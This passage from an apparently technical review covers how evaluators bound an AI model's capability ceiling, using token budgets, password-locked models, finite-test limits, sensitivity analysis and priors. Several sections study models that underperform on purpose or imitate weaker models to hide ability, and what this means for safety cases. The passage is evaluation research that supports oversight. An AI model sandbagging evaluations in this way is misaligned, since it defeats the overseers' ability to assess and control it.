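An asymptote in the token budget is also not yet the elicitation ceiling, since a better prompt could lift the whole curve. For prompts, Spangher and colleagues borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. They run several independent searches for small prompt changes that improve a model's performance, and count how often the searches find the same ones. If S is the number of different improvements found, a the number found exactly once and b the number found exactly twice, the estimated total is

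S + a(a − 1) / (2(b + 1)).

With 40 improvements found, ten of them once and nine twice, the estimated total is 44.5, which leaves only four or five to find. If 20 had been found once and four twice, the estimated total would be 78, and the searches would have found barely half. The formula tends to underestimate the total. A fitted curve then predicts how much the missing improvements would add to the score. In checks on data already collected, its predictions eight improvements ahead were typically off by about 0.02.

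When a third and a fourth team find nothing new, this lets an evaluator measure whether the teams keep rediscovering the same things. But the estimate covers only what searches of that kind could find. If every team tries the same style of prompt, their agreement is no evidence about what other styles would find.

### Rules that end or misdirect an attempt

Some plateaus appear because the attempts have already ended. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, software stopped an attempt once another model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent. Without feedback, this ended 94% of the attempts on FrontierMath, 98% on Humanity's Last Exam and all of those on HealthBench, and hardly any attempts used their whole token budget. An attempt that has ended cannot add a success at a larger budget, so the curve has to flatten. The plateau shows that the models had run out of different answers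 under those rules. On TerminalBench, by contrast, about a third of the attempts without feedback used the whole budget, and all six models were still improving at the cap.

A model can also score higher on the same token budget when an evaluator splits it across several attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten separate attempts that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. The average success rate rose from 0.50 to 0.78 on HealthBench, which had the flattest curves, and from 0.42 to 0.61 on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro it rose by only 0.03. A user would still need some way to pick out the successful attempt, which is easy for working code and hard for medical advice.

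A model that often runs out of tokens would not necessarily score higher with a larger limit. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on agent tests that government institutes from several countries ran jointly. One unnamed model, Model E, hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Yet raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference to its success rate.

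In the transcripts, Model E restated nearly the same plan from one step to the next in 55% of its attempts, and it made the same tool call at least three times in a row in 29%. The testers concluded that it was using its tokens unproductively. That plausibly explains why more tokens didn't help, but it doesn't show that the measured score is the model's ceiling. A scaffold that interrupted the loops might have raised the score, and the testers did not try one.

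Model F, by contrast, reached its budget limit on only 19% of its failed Cybench tasks and usually stopped long before. But a low rate of exhausted budgets doesn't show that a score is near the model's ceiling either, because *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) found that the point where an agent stops is not the limit of what it can do.

Both models in the joint exercise had mostly stopped improving before one million tokens, whereas all ten in the UK institute's capture-the-flag tests were still improving at 50 million. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that an evaluator cannot assume one model's plateau applies to another.

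Problems in the test environment can also lower a score. Seah and colleagues had a language model scan the Intercode transcripts, and it flagged failed attempts to reach the internet in nearly all of the 40 or so hard tasks but in very few easy ones. If those tasks needed a connection that the test machine lacked, even a more capable model would have failed them. But the agents may have tried to go online only once they were stuck. A person would have to read some of the transcripts to find out.

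Extra elicitation work may lower a score. The testers tried two prompts meant to help, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other adding a worked example. Model E's success rate on Intercode fell from 0.675 to about 0.62 with either prompt, and Model F's fell from 0.565 to 0.556 with one and 0.508 with the other. The ceiling depends on the best result in the class, so these failed attempts don't change it. They are a reason not to judge the elicited fraction by the hours spent on elicitation.

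### Models with a hidden ability

In an ordinary evaluation, nobody knows the model's ceiling, so evaluators can't check how much of it an elicitation method recovers. *The Elicitation Game* avoids this problem by using models whose hidden ability is known. The researchers trained language models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. They measured the models' full ability with the password, then tried to recover it by other means. Comparing the two results gave them the elicited fraction. Some models had an ordinary password lock, and others had a new kind that the researchers designed to resist elicitation.

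The researchers focused on prompting and activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs. They compared both with fine-tuning, or further training on examples. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the actual ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the models with the resistant lock. Combining techniques seemed to work better than using one alone, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can do it.

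The programming result is the troubling one for evaluators, because a team that had only prompts would have recorded a low score, failed to raise it despite its best efforts, and had no sign that the model could do better. The team would have had no warning from its multiple-choice results either, because prompting worked there against the same kind of lock.

### What a finite number of tests can certify

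A password is one string among an astronomical number, so an evaluator has almost no chance of guessing it by trying prompts at random. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), an International Conference on Machine Learning paper, makes this kind of limit precise by distinguishing claims about average performance, which finite tests can support, from claims about every possible input, which such tests generally cannot support.

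Suppose an evaluator wants a model's average success rate on each of m task mixes, all within an error of ε, with at most a probability δ of missing on any of them. When the mixes overlap, results from one common sample can serve for all of them. The evaluator weights each result by how much more common that task is in the mix of interest than in the sample. The number of attempts needed is then at most of the order of

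(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²,

where V measures how far the mixes lie from the best common sample and is zero if they are all identical. When they share no tasks, the evaluator may need of the order of m/ε² attempts, about as many as for testing each mix separately. These results hold whatever goes on inside the model.

An elicitation ceiling is a maximum over set-ups, and Wu and colleagues show that when mixes are unrelated, finding the worst one is as hard as estimating them all. The 12 named scaffolds are unrelated in this sense, because an attempt with one scaffold cannot be reweighted into an attempt with another. Estimating one success rate to within 0.05 takes roughly 400 attempts, so estimating all 12 takes about 4,800, which is a lot but feasible. We cannot calculate such a total for a class with no complete list of set-ups.

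Claims about every input are much harder to certify. Take a program that receives n binary digits and answers 0 or 1, and let 1 mean that it did something dangerous. The evaluator wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ inputs produce a 1, to within M. Wu and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently large n, no method using T queries can reliably do this if

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2).

The proof compares a program that never answers 1 with a program that answers 1 only on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. With T this small, the evaluator has at most a one-in-four chance of querying the block, and otherwise sees only zeros from both programs. For 40 binary digits and an M of 1,000, about 137 million queries would be too few to tell a harmless program from one with 2,001 dangerous inputs. The second program is also simple, since it only checks whether the input falls between two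 numbers.

The test can still work if the evaluator knows something about the model's structure. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an evaluator knows that the program is a parity function, testing it on 20 random inputs would therefore miss a wrong program less than one time in a million. Wu and colleagues expect the negative result to hold for language models but have not proved it.

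A dangerous input that nobody could find by searching is still a concern if someone who trained the model knows it, or if it consists of circumstances that will arise naturally in use but never in a test. A developer could fairly argue that such an input does little harm if the only people looking for it are outsiders searching blindly.

### The argument that behavioural tests give no upper bound

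*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a general argument that behavioural tests can show what a model is able to distinguish, but cannot show what it is unable to distinguish unless the model cooperates.

1. A model's reply depends on the input only through the distinctions that the model draws. If two inputs look the same to it, it gives both the same reply. (Mahran treats any random seed as part of the input, and assumes that the model remembers nothing from one question to the next.)
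2. Suppose that no reply is correct for both of two inputs. A model that cannot tell them apart must get at least one wrong. Getting both right therefore shows that the model draws the distinction, and this gives the lower bound.
3. A model can disregard a distinction that it draws, but it cannot act on one that it does not draw. A model that draws all the distinctions of a weaker model could therefore, in principle, give exactly the weaker model's replies.
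4. The evaluator sees only replies, and the model stays the same throughout the test.
5. It follows that a strong model which behaves exactly like a weak one produces the same record as the weak one. This holds however many questions the evaluator asks and however cleverly each follows from the last.
6. Failure therefore shows that a distinction is missing only if the evaluator also assumes that the model succeeds whenever it can. Mahran calls a model that meets this condition cooperative.

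The fifth step restates the observational equivalence from the running example. The argument depends mostly on this step, which would hold without the theory of distinctions. The theory adds an explanation of when the imitation is possible. A model that misses a distinction the evaluator tests for cannot hide this under any strategy.

Mahran acknowledges two limits to the argument. The third step shows that a suitable set of replies exists, not that a real model could work them out and keep them up over thousands of questions. The bounds also concern distinctions, not skill, and a program that merely copies its input draws every distinction but can do nothing useful. The argument therefore establishes that a safety case resting on failed behavioural tests alone must assume cooperation and should state that assumption, but it does not establish that any existing model hides anything.

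An evaluator also cannot detect hidden ability from failures alone, because models that really are weak fail too, and a detector based on failures would flag them most reliably. To call a low score suspicious, the evaluator needs an independent expectation of what an honest model would have scored.

### Conditions under which elicitation does bound the risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay by Josh Clymer, examines what a developer would have to show to justify an upper bound on a model's capability. It separates two tasks that are usually both called elicitation. One is bounding what other people could get out of the model, and the other is bounding what the model itself might do in use that it did not do in the test.

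For the first task, the team doing the elicitation must be at least as capable as the people it stands in for. The essay's example is 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber and outperform all the lone attackers likely to try, but who do not outperform the whole research community, whose methods keep improving. The bound therefore holds only for a fixed situation, and the developer has to repeat the evaluation as methods advance. Repeating it works only while the weights remain secure, because the developer cannot recall a copy that others already hold.

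For the second task, one of a developer's two options is to prompt a version of the model trained to help with any request. The developer then has to list the plausible reasons for underperformance, argue that the training removed most of them, and show that the rest are unlikely. Evidence might include scores that follow the trend of earlier models, or that are higher on easy questions than on hard ones, as is normal. The essay judged that models of its time were probably incapable of underperforming selectively on the tasks that matter most. That judgement covers only those models, so each new model needs its own assessment.

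The other route is to fine-tune the model on the kind of task in question, and it depends on three conditions:

- If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it would also underperform on the training tasks.
- The training signal gives underperformance a worse mark than full effort.
- Training removes the behaviour that it marks down, and the improvement carries over to the test tasks.

Each condition can fail for ordinary reasons. The first can fail when there are only ten dangerous tasks, split evenly between training and testing, because the one task on which the model underperforms may end up in the test half. The second fails if human graders can't recognise the model's best work, or if human demonstrators show it a method that suits people better than models. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so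 training them to work like the experts could make them worse. The third can fail because a developer may be able to afford only a handful of demonstrations, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only the approaches that a model tries.

Experiments with password-locked models bear directly on the third condition. Besides *The Elicitation Game*, Mahran cites earlier work by Greenblatt and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the locked ability. Redwood Research points out two weaknesses in evidence of this kind. Researchers built the locks deliberately, and a model that came to underperform during ordinary training might respond differently. The experiments can also test only whether an ability can be recovered when the researchers already know how to display it.

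One premise of Mahran's argument is that the model stays the same throughout the test. Fine-tuning weakens this premise directly. A model that exactly imitates a weaker one may stop doing so when training rewards better answers, so the evaluator no longer has to assume that the original model cooperated. Adding random noise to a model's weights also weakens the premise. Mahran reports experiments by Tice and colleagues in which models instructed to underperform scored better with suitable noise in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Noise also raised the scores of two password-locked models that received no password. The evidence is much more limited for models that are told to do their best but come across an incentive to underperform, because it comes from a single model.

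The other premises still hold after fine-tuning. The evaluator still sees only replies, and a fine-tuned model's failure looks the same whether the model lacks the ability or the training did not elicit it. Nearly all possible inputs also remain untested, so the result of Wu and colleagues still applies. In effect, fine-tuning replaces an assumption about the model's cooperation with the three conditions about training. This is an improvement because an evaluator can examine the training data, check whether graders recognise good work, and try the procedure on locked models.

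A model may score higher after fine-tuning because the training taught it something new. The new score is still a lower bound on the ceiling if the class of elicitation effort includes people who can retrain the model, but it may be higher than people could reach if the class covers only those who type prompts into a paid service.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example fine-tunes the model, and its success rate rises from 0.30 to 0.36. Suppose also that the same procedure recovered at least 90% of the hidden ability in every locked model the developer tried it on. Ignoring sampling uncertainty, if the procedure works as well here, the ceiling for people who can fine-tune is at most 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.40, which is below the threshold. But the 90% figure comes from deliberately locked models, and no number of further attempts by the fine-tuned model would show whether it applies to this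 one.

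## Fixing the unknown at several values and repeating the analysis

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst fixes an unknown quantity at several values in turn, repeats the analysis with each, and reports all the results. The value at which the conclusion changes is the tipping point. An evaluator who cannot check that a fine-tuning procedure recovers 90% of a model's hidden ability can still calculate how low that figure would have to be to change the conclusion. In the running example, the model succeeded 36% of the time after fine-tuning, so its ceiling would reach the threshold of 0.50 if the procedure recovered only 0.36 / 0.50, or 72%, of the ability.

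### The 60 successes under four assumptions

Medical researchers often have the same problem. If sicker patients were more likely to receive a drug and nobody recorded how sick they were, researchers cannot tell from the data how much of the difference in outcomes comes from the drug. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (Oganisian, 2026) gives a procedure for such cases. Here is a version of it for the original test, which had 60 successes in 200 attempts and no fine-tuning.

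1. Write the quantity that matters as a formula containing the unidentified one. Here the ceiling is c = p / f, where p is the long-run success rate and f is the elicited fraction.
2. Choose the values of f to try. Include the null value, at which the usual assumption is exactly true. Here that is 1, because the test then missed nothing. Give a reason for each of the other values.
3. Repeat the analysis at each value, including the sampling interval.
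4. Report every result, including any that would reverse the verdict.
5. Solve for the tipping point.

| Assumed elicited fraction | Estimated ceiling | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.47 to 0.73 |

Published measurements support using the lower values. The UK AI Security Institute's runs with large token budgets implied that the usual budgets had limited the elicited fraction to at most about 0.7 on one benchmark and 0.8 on another, so 0.75 is a fairly ordinary value. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) provides a precedent for a value near 0.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects, with the paper's simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best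 public scaffold. The elicited fraction in the paper's test was therefore at most 0.53 for any class of effort that includes the public scaffold.

If we ignore sampling uncertainty, the estimated ceiling equals the threshold when f is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. To keep the upper end of the interval below the threshold, f must exceed about 0.73, so the assumed value of 0.75 is only just high enough. With the wider interval for five attempts at each of 40 tasks, which ended at 0.44, f would have to exceed 0.88.

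More attempts help estimate the tipping point more precisely, although they provide no information about f. The tipping point depends only on the success rate, which is identified, and on the threshold, which the developer has set. With 20,000 attempts and the same score, the figure of 0.73 would fall to 0.61. The remaining dispute would be about whether the evaluator had reached 60% of the ceiling, that is, whether methods the evaluator didn't try could raise the success rate by two-thirds, from 0.30 to 0.50.

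Critics then have something specific to dispute. Oganisian calls it "a lazy critique" to object only that a study may have missed some influence, because that is true of every study. Saying that a model might do better with more elicitation is the same kind of objection. A more useful one would name an elicitation method and give reasons to think it could add 20 percentage points.

Oganisian prefers to show the results for all the values tried, because readers may disagree about how large a departure from the usual assumption is plausible. In one invented study of 300 patients, a treatment appears to lower the remission rate by 31 percentage points, with an interval from 23 to 39, but nobody recorded how toxic each patient's condition was at the start. The interval reaches zero if a difference of one standard deviation in toxicity changes the odds of receiving the treatment and the odds of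 remission by a factor of about 2.7 each, in opposite directions. Oganisian considers effects of that size fairly typical and so calls the result sensitive. A reader who thought them implausibly large would call it robust.

Varying one quantity at a time can also be misleading. Suppose the automatic grader in the running example misses some genuine successes. The elicited fraction is then the product of two unknowns, the share of the ceiling that the model reached and the share of its successes that the grader recorded. If either is 0.75 and the other is 1, the ceiling is 0.40. If both are 0.75, the elicited fraction is 0.56 and the ceiling is 0.53, which is above the threshold. When the two shares are equal, the verdict changes once each falls to the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77. Epidemiologists use a similar shortcut to calculate the E-value, which is the strength of the weakest unrecorded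 influence that would explain a result away, assuming it acts equally strongly on treatment and outcome.

### Claude Opus 4.6 under other assumptions

In March 2026, Alexander Barry applied this approach to METR's time horizons in the same note that described the correction to the fitting procedure. METR had estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Barry focused on this model because its horizon was the longest METR had measured by then, so few tasks were long enough to constrain its curve.

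METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. The fitting method penalises these failures heavily. A failure at a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood by about 6.9, ten times as much as a failure at a predicted rate of 50%. Making the curve less steep is the only way to reduce this penalty, and it also changes the predictions for long tasks.

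Barry's remedy was a reliability ceiling, the highest success rate a statistical model allows on very easy tasks. Multiplying every predicted probability by 0.995 limits the penalty for any single failure to about 5.3 units. Barry took the value from research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts, and admits that it "was not carefully considered". Language models have no obvious reason to fail at the human rate, and the same research would equally support 0.99. The weak justification did little harm here, because the horizon fell only to about 11.2 hours. But testing a single value doesn't show how quickly the result would change at 0.99 or 0.98. The reliability ceiling is also identifiable in principle, since a few thousand very easy tasks would be enough to measure it.

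Barry also changed every outcome on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 9, even though the change can only improve the model's results. The 80% horizon rose from about 1 hour 10 minutes to just over 2 hours. The original and new curves cross at roughly five and a half hours, where both predict success about 61% of the time. On one-minute tasks, the new curve predicts a success rate above 99%, compared with 98% for the original. Removing the failures on short tasks makes the new curve steeper, so it falls faster beyond the crossing point and reaches 50% sooner. The model's results on long tasks are identical in both analyses, so the three-hour difference comes entirely from a formula that uses short tasks to predict long ones.

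Barry tried 11 alternatives to the standard fit. Some changed the shape of the curve, some reduced the influence of surprising results, and others just smoothed the observed success rates. For Opus 4.6, the highest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the highest 80% horizon was about twice the lowest. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon, as one would expect if the standard curve is too flat.

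The choice of tasks mattered more. About 15% of METR's tasks have public prompts and solutions, which a model could have seen in training. Without them, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of this fall came from removing the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which are machine-learning engineering problems and are all public. Opus 4.6 solved one of them on every attempt, while its predecessor had never solved it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. If the successes are genuine, dropping the tasks discards real evidence of ability. Barry suspects that the fall mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, which seems the most likely explanation.

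### Noise in the human times

How long people need for METR's tasks is also uncertain. Barry estimated that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, because the extremes of noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Few of the longest tasks have measured times, and Barry expressed surprise in a forum comment that critics had not said more about this.

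To estimate the effect, Barry used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate":

1. Add further random noise to the human times and refit the curve. Do this for 200 simulated data sets at each noise level λ, where a λ of 1 adds as much noise as the times already contain.
2. Fit the trend H(λ) = H(0) × e^(bλ), where H is the horizon and b measures how fast it grows with noise.
3. Set λ to −1, which stands for times without any noise, and read off H(0) × e^(−b).

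The correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The third step assumes, without data, that the trend observed as noise is added continues as noise is removed. When the added noise was about equal to the noise already in the times, the horizon in 95% of the simulated data sets ranged from unchanged to 150% longer. METR's summary therefore allows for a true reduction anywhere between zero and 60%. A cruder check, which capped all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%.

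The correction also assumes that the noise is lognormal. Korenblit, a data-science student, reported in a forum comment that a heavier-tailed distribution predicted held-out timings better. Nobody appears to have reviewed that analysis, but it illustrates that repeated timings can test the shape of the noise, though they cannot remove the noise from times already recorded.

### Changing several assumptions together

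Barry also combined the noise correction with the private tasks for four of the curves. The table gives the resulting 50% horizons of Opus 4.6 in hours. For the last three curves, the uncorrected figures are approximate and are calculated from the percentage changes in METR's note.

| Curve | All tasks | Noise correction only | Private tasks only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
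| Reliability ceiling of 0.995 | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| One slope shared by all models | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull survival curve | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

Suppose a developer had set a capability threshold at a 50% horizon of six hours. Any single change in the table to METR's standard analysis leaves Opus 4.6 above the threshold, at 7.2 hours or more. Combining the noise correction with the private tasks puts it below the threshold on all four curves, at between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. Reporting only the single changes would have made the verdict look robust.

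A reader also could not have worked out the joint result from the separate changes. The noise correction lowers the standard estimate by 4.4 hours and the private tasks lower it by 4.8, so adding the two reductions would leave 2.8 hours. Applying the two percentage reductions in turn would leave 4.6 hours. The actual figure is 5.3 hours, probably because both changes reduce the influence of the same few long tasks.

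With both changes, the four curves agree to within 9%. This is limited reassurance, because all four use the same noise estimate and the same extrapolation, and an error in either would shift them together.

Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimate inside METR's confidence intervals. This is only partly reassuring, because changing the assumptions also moves the interval. In a January discussion of the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put its error bars at a factor of about 2 in each direction, and wider for recent models. A factor of 2 either side of 5.3 hours would run from 2.7 to 10.6 hours, which excludes the published estimate of 12.0 hours. An analyst should therefore recalculate the interval for every set of assumptions.

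### What cross-validation can decide

The choice of curve can be partly tested against the data. Barry cross-validated the curves by testing each on a task family left out of the fit, much as Nguyen and Fithian did with groups of families. The logistic curve with one slope for all models had the lowest error on both measures, and Nguyen and Fithian also preferred a single slope to separate ones. These results are a reason to prefer 8.4 hours to 12.0 when all tasks are included and the times are left uncorrected. The Weibull curve, the reliability ceiling and the standard logistic curve predicted about equally well, so the data give little basis for choosing among them.

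Cross-validation cannot show whether the noise correction is right. It scores a curve on how well it predicts success from the recorded human times, errors included, so a curve that was correct for the true times could easily score worse. It also cannot show whether the public tasks belong in the analysis, because a model that remembered the answers would have the same successes as one that worked them out. Evidence about the model's training data could help answer that question.

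Barry's note did not test the effect of letting tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which was too large a change for it, although Barry thought such refinements unlikely to move results outside the intervals. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on a forum, allowed for such differences and concluded that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold, whereas Barry's alternative curves had differed by only a factor of 2. Part of the disagreement is over whether an 80% success rate refers to a task of typical difficulty for its length or to the average over all tasks of that length, which give different answers. The reanalysis also found that four growth trends fit METR's results equally well. The 95% interval for when horizons will reach 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033 with a linear trend and July 2028 to March 2032 with a quadratic one.

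### Forecasts under low and high elicitation

Forecasts can eventually be compared with outcomes, so they can test how well a range of fixed values covers what happens. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast the scores of leading models for January 2026. They extended a straight-line trend in ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and used an S-shaped curve to convert ratings into benchmark scores. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from their own simple scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecast added the best publicly reported results. No such results existed for RE-Bench, so they made only one forecast for it. A RE-Bench score of 0 is the performance of the starting code, and 1 is that of human experts.

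| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.13 |

The outcomes come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and the RE-Bench figure covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Only the SWE-bench score fell between the two forecasts. On Cybench, the range was narrow and the outcome was 16 points above it. Pimpale and colleagues had explained that the range was narrow because far less work had gone into eliciting good performance on Cybench. The gap between the two forecasts thus reflected how much elicitation work had been done so far, which is a poor guide to how much more performance could be elicited.

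Both forecasts also assumed that the existing trend would continue. Pimpale and colleagues warned that models that reason at length before answering might exceed it. Their two scenarios varied elicitation while holding the trend fixed, so neither covered this possibility.

Their dates for reaching 90% have mostly proved too late. On SWE-bench Verified, the low-elicitation date was January 2028, but Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.00% by 1 September 2026, 16 months earlier, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). It used mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model "just a bash shell and a problem". This scaffold does not exactly match the original but is at least as simple. The high-elicitation date of about March 2026 was much closer. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard compiled from other sites, lists 93.9% for Claude Mythos, and METR was testing an early version of that model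 in March 2026.

On Cybench, the high-elicitation date was December 2026, with an interval starting in April. The web page *Cybench* reports that Opus 4.6, which METR had already measured by March, solved all 35 of the 40 challenges that Anthropic used in its tests. If the model had failed the other five, its score would still have been 87.5%.

The SWE-bench results also show why a value of f from one model may not suit another. A simple scaffold had an elicited fraction of at most 0.53 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Opus 5, the fraction is at least 0.97, because no ceiling can exceed 1. Scaffolds still matter, though. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models scored significantly higher when Epoch re-evaluated them after upgrading its scaffold in February 2026.

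### Objections to fixed values

A developer who wants a particular verdict could choose values that produce it. If the evaluator in the running example tried only 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the ceilings would run from 0.30 to 0.43, all below the threshold. Publishing the list before the test makes this harder, but a developer could still commit in advance to a list of favorable values. Reporting the tipping point protects better because the tipping point is 0.6 whichever values are on the list. The developer must then argue openly that the elicited fraction is above 0.6.

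The number of combinations is a practical problem. Five unknown quantities with four values each make 1,024 combinations. With METR's 10,000 bootstrap rounds per interval, the analyst would have to fit more than ten million curves. For this reason, Barry calculated the noise-corrected horizons without intervals.

Economists often have to fix some quantities in a model before they can estimate the others. Alegre Canton (2026), in *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models*, proposes a way to choose which ones to fix. In one example, about firms that enter and leave a market, the data cannot determine all three of a firm's entry cost, its running cost and the scrap value it recovers on leaving, so an economist must fix one of them. Of 14 earlier studies, ten fixed the scrap value and four the running cost. When the economist predicts how firms would respond to a 20%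 tax, a small error in the scrap value barely changes the prediction, but a similar error in the running cost changes it a great deal.

Alegre Canton's statistic ranks such choices without refitting the model for each one. For one result that depends on m fixed quantities, it is

K = √m × √(Σ (dᵢ × Δᵢ)²),

where dᵢ is the change in the result per unit of error in quantity i, once the model has re-estimated everything else, and Δᵢ is the scale of a plausible error. The best choice has the smallest K, which minimises the worst bias that small errors could cause. An evaluator with many unknowns could compare the terms dᵢ × Δᵢ to find the few quantities that deserve a full grid.

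The statistic has two weaknesses for this purpose. Choosing the Δᵢ still requires judgement about what is plausible, and the dᵢ describe the effects of small errors only. In the running example, at an elicited fraction f of 0.75, the ceiling changes by 0.30 / 0.75², or 0.53, per unit of f, so a plausible error of 0.25 gives a K of 0.13. But lowering f by 0.25 raises the ceiling by 0.20, while raising f by 0.25 lowers it by only 0.10. K understates the error in the dangerous direction, so it can't replace the grid for a quantity as influential as f.

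A more basic objection is that the list of results isn't weighted by how probable each one is. In the table for the 60 successes, two of the four ceilings are below the threshold. Adding rows for elicited fractions of 0.9 and 0.8 would make it four of six without making the model any safer. Weights are unnecessary if good evidence puts the elicited fraction clearly on one side of 0.6. But the published measurements make both 0.5 and 0.75 believable, so the analysis shows only that the verdict depends on which is right. Oganisian points out that fixing a quantity amounts to adopting a prior with all its weight on one value. Spreading that weight over several values would give a single averaged answer.

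## Averaging over the unknown with a prior

An evaluator who finds elicited fractions of 0.75 and 0.5 equally believable can put half the weight on each. The ceiling in the running example is then 0.40 or 0.60 with equal probability, so it has a one-half chance of exceeding the threshold of 0.50. Weights like these form a prior, a probability distribution over an unknown quantity that the analyst states before using the data. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to give an updated distribution, the posterior. When the data identify a quantity, its posterior narrows as they accumulate, and analysts who began with different priors usually reach similar posteriors. Repeating the evaluator's test does not produce this agreement about the elicited fraction.

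### The part of the posterior that stays fixed

*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) gives the general result for models in which the data depend directly on only some of the parameters. In the running example, the number of successes depends directly on the long-run success rate p but not on the elicited fraction f.

1. Write the joint prior as prior(p) × prior(f | p). The second factor is what the evaluator would believe about f after learning the exact value of p.
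2. Multiply by the likelihood L(p), which is the probability of 60 successes in 200 attempts. It does not contain f, so the product is L(p) × prior(p) × prior(f | p).
3. Divide by the total of this product over all values of p and f, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For each p, prior(f | p) already adds up to 1, so the total is the same as for L(p) × prior(p) alone.
4. The result is

posterior(p, f) = posterior(p) × prior(f | p).

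The test changes only the distribution of the success rate p, not that of the elicited fraction f given p. Suppose the evaluator considers every f from 0.5 to 1 equally likely, whatever the value of p. With p at 0.30, the ceiling p/f exceeds 0.50 when f is below 0.6, which has a probability of 0.20. Including sampling uncertainty, with a flat prior for p, raises this probability only to 0.21. With p at 0.40 instead, and sampling uncertainty again left out, it would be 0.60.

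With 200 attempts, the middle 95% of the posterior for the ceiling runs from about 0.27 to 0.63. With 20,000 attempts and the same score, it runs from about 0.30 to 0.59, and further attempts barely change it. This hundredfold increase in attempts makes the interval for the success rate ten times narrower, but the interval for the ceiling keeps about three-quarters of its width.

Statisticians have worked with such posteriors for decades. Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, trace the idea back at least to Leamer in 1974. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016), which follows work including Poirier's 1998 paper, proves that even with unlimited data, the data only locate a region of possible values, and the prior determines the probabilities inside it. *On Bayesian Oracle Properties* (2015) cites an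 example by Moon and Schorfheide in which the posterior ends up uniform over an interval that more data does not shrink.

The evaluator's overall distribution for f can change even though prior(f | p) stays fixed, an effect Gustafson calls indirect learning. No ceiling can exceed 1, so f can't be lower than p. A long-run success rate of 0.80, for example, would rule out every elicited fraction below 0.80.

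The distribution can also move because of how the evaluator built the prior. Suppose she treats f and the ceiling c as independent, with f uniform from 0.5 to 1 and c uniform from 0 to 1. For any given f, the success rate is then uniform from 0 to f, so a rate near 0.30 is more likely if f is low. Learning that p is 0.30 raises the probability that f is below 0.6 from 0.20 to 0.26. More attempts don't change this, because the shift comes entirely from her assumption that f and c are independent. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) distinguishes priors that start from the identified quantity from priors that start from the unidentified one. An evaluator should therefore say which she started from.

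### Flat priors on different scales

An evaluator with no idea of the elicited fraction might want a prior that favours no value. Laplace used uniform priors for this purpose (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, *The Bayesian Way*, 2025). But a prior that is uniform for one quantity is not uniform for another that depends on it. The table shows the results for the running example, ignoring sampling error.

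| Prior | Average ceiling | Probability that the ceiling exceeds 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Elicited fraction uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Elicited fraction uniform from 0.3 to 1 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
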